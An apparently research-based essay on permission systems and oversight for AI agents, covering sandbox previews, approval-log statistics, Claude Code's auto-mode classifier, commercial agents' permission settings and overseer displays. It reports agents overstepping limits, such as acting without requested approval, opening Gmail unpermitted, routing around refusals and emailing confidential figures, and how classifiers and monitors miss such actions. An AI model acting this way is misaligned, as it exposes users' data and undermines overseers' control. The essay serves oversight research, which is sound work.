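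Making the decisions themselves easier is more promising. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and reports what changed. In one test, the user had asked the agent to run a deployment tool. The tool also replaced a source file with a single comment, which the report made obvious. In another, a database command dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Claude Code's auto mode had let both commands through. The reports went to an automatic approver, but they are short, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, and a person could read them too. A sandbox can show that a script sends an email, but not whether the recipient should have it.

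Asking less often may also help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not evidence about real people, who also make mistakes when fresh. But it explains how asking users whenever the record is thin can make their other answers less reliable, as well as taking up their time.

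Fixed refusals, such as a company's ban on sending payroll data to unapproved addresses, avoid this problem for the worst actions because they don't depend on recorded approvals, but they cover only the dangers that someone foresaw.

### Selective recording

Even a perfectly attentive user judges only what the agent proposes, and only when the software prompts her for approval. If the agent never suggests archiving files, the record can't show that she would have preferred archiving them to deleting them.

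Researchers who study human decisions call a similar problem *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) defines it as the bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. Likewise, nobody learns what a refused deletion would have done. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew.

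*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under two assumptions. Whether a case gets a label must depend only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting one. Approval records can violate both. The user may refuse to send a file because of a phone call that isn't in the log. And if a rule always allows a certain action, she never gets the chance to judge it.

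Automatic review makes the gaps much larger. Amazon's staff tried out Kiro's new reviewer, a language model that approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and refers uncertain cases to the user. In a sample week, existing rules settled about 70 per cent of actions. The reviewer handled the rest and sent about 2 per cent of those to the user, or roughly one in 170 of all actions. Kiro had previously asked the user about one tool call in six. The two rates come from different groups of users, and rules that always ask the user would add some answers under the new system. The answers also concern unusually doubtful cases, so they are a poor sample of ordinary work.

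Treating automatic approvals as human ones would fill these gaps with false evidence. The office assistant's user has allowed 58 project edits and refused two, which puts the 95 per cent bound on refusals at about 10 per cent. Suppose a permission system with a looser standard starts making edits without asking. After a thousand automatic edits, the log contains 1,058 entries marked "accept" and two marked "reject". The same calculation now gives a bound of 0.6 per cent, so the edits meet a far stricter standard even though the user has answered no new questions.

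The region can also spread. If a system allows any action within a distance ε of an approved one and then logs that action as approved, it can next allow actions as far as 2ε from anything she approved, and as far as *k*ε after *k* rounds. An assistant that may edit files one folder away from an approved file could reach the payroll folder in a few small-looking steps. Counting only human answers prevents both problems. Random checks like those suggested for VEPA would give every kind of action a chance of being judged, as the second assumption requires.

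### Old approvals and other people's

In the experiment with 113 people, participants first said how they wanted an assistant to handle several example actions, then faced the same actions minutes later in a simulated day. Among those who approved every action themselves, the outcome matched their earlier preference only about 75 per cent of the time. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found the real prompt more persuasive than the example.

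A system can allow for changing preferences by giving old answers less weight. If the user gives *r* answers a month and an answer loses half its weight every *h* months, the total weight of the record can never exceed

$$n_{\max}\approx\frac{r\,h}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose the office assistant makes 400 requests a month, in the same proportions as its record, and *h* is one month. The record then counts as at most about 430 answers about emails, 87 about project edits and 14 about deletions. Even if the user approved every deletion from now on, the 95 per cent upper bound on the refusal rate for deletions would never fall below about 18 per cent. A system that adapts quickly can therefore never become confident about rare actions.

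Consent can also end while the user's preferences stay the same. If she let the assistant send files to a client for the length of a contract, the permission should end with the contract, even if her last approval was recent. Reweighting the data can't reveal that the permission has ended, so a standing rule needs an end date or a stated condition for ending. Approval of a single action ends once the action has run, and after that it is only evidence of what she might accept.

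One person's approvals can also be poor evidence of what another person would approve. Turan asked a language model to play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge the same 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. A system that learned from the pragmatic reviewer but worked for the cautious one would misjudge at least 42 actions, or about a third. Real colleagues may differ more or less than these simulated reviewers.

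*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between decision-makers. If similar cases go to both lenient and strict ones, the lenient decisions reveal outcomes that the strict ones would have hidden. The paper describes the assumptions needed for a full answer as too strong. A lenient colleague's approvals could show what an agent's action does, but they would not show that a stricter colleague consents to it.

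Agreement between people is not reliable evidence of consent either. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with human decisions in cases where experts are consistent. In its simulations, this method worked best except under the conditions in which it is known to fail, and the results depended on the biases the experts shared. Fatigue is one bias that people can share. In Anthropic's study, 86 per cent of the testers approved a dangerous command.

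### Stated rules and a separate classifier

If past clicks are such poor evidence, a permission system could ignore them and judge each action by stated rules. This is roughly how Claude Code's auto mode works, according to its documentation and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

1. The software first applies the user's and the company's explicit rules to refuse an action or ask about it.
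2. Actions that only read, and most edits inside the project, go ahead. So do actions covered by narrow "allow" rules. Auto mode suspends the very broad ones, such as permission to run anything in Python.
3. A separate model, the classifier, checks the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and slower reasoning reviews whatever it flags.
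4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

The classifier's rules are in ordinary language. Some are absolute, such as the rule against sending secrets outside. Others have listed exceptions or yield to a specific instruction. Anthropic explains that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the shared history of the code with a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

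This approach works from the first action, isn't subject to fatigue, and can't count its own past decisions as consent. Outside the experiment, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

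In an earlier test, the classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The system was designed to avoid relying on past clicks, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because she had approved something similar earlier.

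A classifier also can't apply limits that nobody has stated, however good it is. The three checkers tested in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* approved most actions outside the permitted scope, and Claude Code's checker also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules and rechecked those 132 actions, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 per cent of them, compared with between 67 and 92 per cent before. Stronger models did not reliably help without the rules. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so everyday miss rates are probably lower.

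Someone therefore has to write the rules, and past behaviour can shape them. Claude Code has a command that drafts a list of trusted destinations, partly from the hosts and storage locations in commands that Claude recently ran. The user has to accept the draft before it takes effect, but she can only accept or discard the whole list, and a tired user can approve a long list as easily as a single command.

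Auto mode is the stronger approach for dangers that almost anyone would recognise, because judging them takes general knowledge rather than knowledge of one user. It is weaker on personal limits. Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

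Under rules like Claude Code's defaults, the office assistant would not need any of the user's 400 answers to treat the accountant as an untrusted destination and withhold the payroll file. But it would also treat the user's regular clients as untrusted until someone named them. The 24 approved client files give the assistant a reason to ask her which clients to trust, with which files, and for how long.

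## Showing overseers what the agent may do

The office assistant's user can't remember 400 decisions, and her manager, who may be held responsible for the payroll data, never saw them. Either may be the overseer, the person or team responsible for what the agent may do. To judge whether the approved region is right, an overseer needs to know which kinds of action the agent takes without asking, how many human answers support each kind and how old those answers are. The overseer also needs to know what happens to a request that fits none of these kinds.

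### What current products show

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents. Where they could, they gave each agent a permission, such as access to an email account or a folder, and tried tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew the permission and tried again.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the user could not see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", the agent sometimes skipped the question, and no setting prevented this |
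| Claude Cowork | Answers to prompts, for instance about deleting files in a folder | Old sessions kept the permission when reopened, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Answers to prompts | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | The agent could open Gmail there without permission |
| Codex | Answers to prompts, or an automatic reviewer, off by default | The reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |

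The Claude chatbot's settings page would have misled an overseer who relied on it. The only sign that the chatbot had created an email draft without asking was a flag in the browser's developer console. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. Companies change these products often, so some details may be out of date.

Permissions are often hard to withdraw in research prototypes too. Of 21 proposed systems, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. None of the product settings Michael and Roesner describe shows how many decisions it is based on or how old those decisions are.

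*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard for organisations that run thousands of agents, partly to help them decide when to give agents more autonomy. Managers could ask it questions in ordinary language, and a language model would answer. Answers about permissions should include the counts they are based on, so that managers can check them against the log.

### What practitioners want to see

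*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over permissions, and 45.8 per cent wanted to see what the agent had accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Another imagined a map of the file system that marked where the agent had been.

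But people don't always read what they ask for. In the same survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded. The researchers therefore recommend making important actions easier to find rather than just showing more information.

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well a display informs them. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6 per cent reported doubting whether agents did what they claimed. The survey recruited participants through professional contacts and social media and relied on their descriptions of their own habits, so these figures may not hold for practitioners in general, let alone for office workers.

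The label "refused" can be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. They couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. If the office assistant's user refuses to let it email the payroll file, she probably doesn't want it to share the file through a web link either. A display should show whether a refusal covers one action or every way of getting the same result.

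### Describing a record in short rules

An overseer won't read hundreds of log entries, so someone has to condense them. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem in medicine. If doctors always give a certain kind of patient the same drug, their records can't show how another drug would have worked. Researchers can compare treatments only in the overlap, the region where the records contain enough patients on each treatment. A statistical model can estimate whether a given patient lies inside the overlap, but a doctor can't tell from the model where the region's boundaries are.

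Their algorithm, OverRule, starts from a table of patients with each person's characteristics and treatment. It produces rules of the form "under 30 and female, or married", in three stages:

1. It scatters artificial patients evenly over all possible combinations of characteristics. It then searches for a short rule that covers nearly all the real patients and as few artificial ones as possible. This describes where there are any data.
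2. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each treatment for each real patient. Patients count as inside the overlap if every treatment has a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set at 10 per cent.
3. The algorithm searches for a second short rule that covers most of the patients inside the overlap and as few as possible of the others.

A new patient belongs to the described region if both rules apply. In the first stage, the algorithm looks for the region *C* that minimises

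$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\mathbb 1[x_i\in C]+\lambda_0K+\lambda_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1[x_i\in C]\ge\alpha$$

The first term is the share of the artificial patients *U* that the rule covers. *K* is the number of clauses, such as "under 30 and female", and *p*_k is the number of conditions in clause *k*. The rule must cover at least a share α of the *m* real patients. Larger values of λ₀ and λ₁ make the rule shorter and less exact. There are too many possible clauses to try them all, so the algorithm adds promising ones step by step and may miss some.

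For permissions, each row of the table would be a proposed action, with characteristics such as tool, data and recipient. The second stage would mark the actions whose answers meet the approval standard. Applying the method to permissions is an argument by analogy, since the tests used medical and employment records.

One of those tests used data from a job-training trial, which other researchers had combined with records of people outside the trial. Oberst and colleagues could check the rules against the true overlap because it consisted of the trial's participants. OverRule's rules, with 21 conditions, averaged 88 per cent accuracy across participants and non-participants. MaxBox, an older method that describes the region as a single box, scored 80 per cent. The statistical model behind both scored 96 per cent, although the error rates listed next to that figure correspond to about 90.

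However, MaxBox's errors were safer for a permission system. It wrongly included 4 per cent of outsiders and left out 35 per cent of insiders, while OverRule included 15 per cent and left out 9 per cent. A wrongly included action may run when it shouldn't, while a wrongly excluded one only leads to an extra question.

Oberst and colleagues also discussed some rules with two surgeons and a medical student. The rules described patients who might receive either a high or a low dose of opioids after surgery. Before seeing the rules, the three said they mainly expected the type of operation to matter. The rules largely matched their expectations, and the clinicians found them easy to interpret.

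One surprising rule separated heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. This was partly because hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures, so the rule may have been picking out patients with more serious heart operations. One surgeon valued being able to find such patterns, which a black-box model could hide. An overseer might likewise notice an odd condition in a permission rule and ask where it came from.

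The clinicians had trouble with a version that described patients outside the overlap, because it was full of double negatives, even though it agreed with the underlying model slightly more often (92 per cent of the time, compared with 90). Their difficulty is a reason for a permission display to list what may run, instead of exceptions to a list of bans. An infectious disease specialist later found a clear clinical meaning in rules about antibiotic guidelines. These findings come from discussions with four people, which did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong rule.

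### Gaps and hidden exceptions

A short rule may cover combinations that never occur in the data. Oberst and colleagues tested this by removing all men with an irregular heartbeat, about 5 per cent of patients, from a set of hospital records. The final rules revealed the gap in 50 to 88 per cent of runs, depending on how much of the data they had to cover. At the settings the researchers recommend for finding such gaps, the rules revealed it in 62 per cent of runs.

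The penalty on length can cause such omissions. Suppose a rule already excludes patients with any of five rare characteristics, which leaves 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent, of all possible combinations, and a real gap makes up a quarter of those. Describing the gap would reduce the share of combinations covered by less than 0.01. If each condition adds 0.01 to the penalty, the two conditions needed to describe the gap add 0.02, so the algorithm gets a better score by leaving it out.

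The rule "email to a colleague" is very short, but it covers an email with the payroll file attached even if none of the 300 approved emails had such an attachment. A longer description could reveal this gap, but overseers might miss it among trivial ones. In one run on the hospital data, 17 of 23 rules excluded no recorded patient. Most rules of this kind only ruled out a combination of two rare features that never occurred together, such as past use of two particular antibiotics.

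Averages can also hide exceptions. The user allowed 97 per cent of project edits and refused two. The refusals could be slips, but if both concerned the budget, she may have a firm rule about it. An overseer should be able to open each row and read the refusals.

The software also has to put each action in the right row. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that sorted 120 tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Simulated bans on each kind of action missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence reduced this only to 11 per cent. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its action labels changed for five of them. A display could therefore show a correct ban on deletion while a deletion tool runs under another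 heading.

### How people use standing rules

The same study included an experiment in August 2026 in which the sorting was correct. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

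One group allowed or denied every action at a prompt. A second group answered prompts about the ten actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, including all seven that went too far. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Decide on every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
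|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

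The participants' rules for private information are the clearest example. No task that day required private information, so a rule of "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions of this kind without hindering any task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people in the group that decided on every action.

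The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules agreed more often. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the groups were not answering exactly comparable sets of requests. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's blocking rate was significantly lower than that of the group deciding on every action, but not significantly lower than that of the group with automatic review. Late recruits all joined the rules group, but the result was similar without them.

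Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although the rules group blocked the least. So an overseer who feels in control may still be approving too much. The study suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, examples of the actions it would send back to them and how often it would do so.

Li and colleagues tested narrower choices in their study of ConLeash, the program that lets users decide how broadly an approval applies. Sixteen people took part in video sessions of about an hour. Before the sessions, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to make prompts go away.

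Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually did something it should not have. For example, after sending a project update to the right company, it emailed confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting grant in 46.3 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts. Existing grants then covered 41.9 per cent of ConLeash's tool calls, so participants were not asked about them again.

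Participants rated how confident they were that later actions would stay within what they intended. The median rating was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. In three further tasks, participants wrote prohibitions in their own words. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly, and the failures involved vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

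This is good evidence that people will use scoped grants when software offers them. It is weaker evidence that the grants protect people, because the results cover participants' choices and ratings, not how often they refused the steps that went too far. One of the researchers also moderated every session, which may have encouraged favourable ratings.

### A one-page display for the office assistant

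Suppose the assistant may act without asking when the 95 per cent upper bound on refusals is below 5 per cent. Its display on 1 December might look like this, with invented dates and cases:

| Kind of action | Decisions | Share allowed | Upper bound on refusal | Last human decision | Nearest approved case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | 300 | 100% | 0.99% | 30 November | Same colleague, same project | Runs |
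| Edit in a project folder | 60 | 97% | 10% | 30 November | Same document | Asks |
| File sent to an outside client | 30 | 80% | 35% | 27 November | Same client, different contract | Asks |
| Deletion | 10 | 40% | 80% | 18 November | The assistant's own draft | Asks |
| New request: payroll file to an accountant | 0 | – | 95% | None | Contract sent to a client | Asks |
| New request: delete a shared folder | 0 | – | 95% | None | The assistant's own draft | Asks |
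| Passwords sent outside the company | 0 | – | – | None | None | Refused by company rule |

Only human answers count as decisions. The bounds come from the Beta calculation used for learned rules, which gives a bound of 95 per cent when there are no answers. The nearest approved case is the approved action that matches the latest request in the most fields.

For the payroll file, the page shows that nobody has ever decided a request like this one. The nearest approved case involved different data and a different kind of recipient, so its approval is weak evidence that people would approve this request. The overseer can also ask whether the user has the authority to send salary data at all, which nobody can determine from the numbers.

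The way a developer groups actions into rows can hide all this. If the developer merged emails and client files into one row called "something sent to someone", that row's upper bound would be about 3.5 per cent, and the payroll file would fall into a row marked "Runs". So an overseer should check what each row includes before looking at its numbers.

Removing the shared folder counts as a deletion, but the nearest approved case is a draft that only the assistant used, so the overseer can learn little from the four approvals. The six refusals may be more informative, especially if one of them concerned shared files. The practitioner study also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which would help here.

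The email row looks the safest now, but it will become less reliable unless the assistant keeps asking her about an occasional sample. Without this, the row will still show 300 decisions and a bound of 0.99 per cent in six months, and readers will be able to tell that the evidence is old only from the date. The bound is also valid only if she read what she approved.

An "asks" status doesn't guarantee protection either, as the experiment with standing rules showed. The page should let the overseer open a row and see how often the user refuses the assistant's requests, although a low refusal rate may only mean that the user has stopped reading them.

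Researchers have tested only parts of such a page on people. Of the 113 participants, only the 35 with standing rules used settings like the three statuses, and ConLeash's 16 participants chose narrow scopes when prompted. Neither group reviewed a summary of past decisions. The medical experts read short rules about patients, not permissions. The practitioners wanted logs and lists of active permissions but did not try a display. None of these studies showed people counts of past approvals, upper bounds on refusal, dates of last decisions or nearest approved cases.

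The researchers could test this directly by giving overseers a page with one bad row, such as the one that merges emails and client files. They could then count how many overseers notice the problem before the payroll file goes out, and check whether the dates and nearest cases help them find it.
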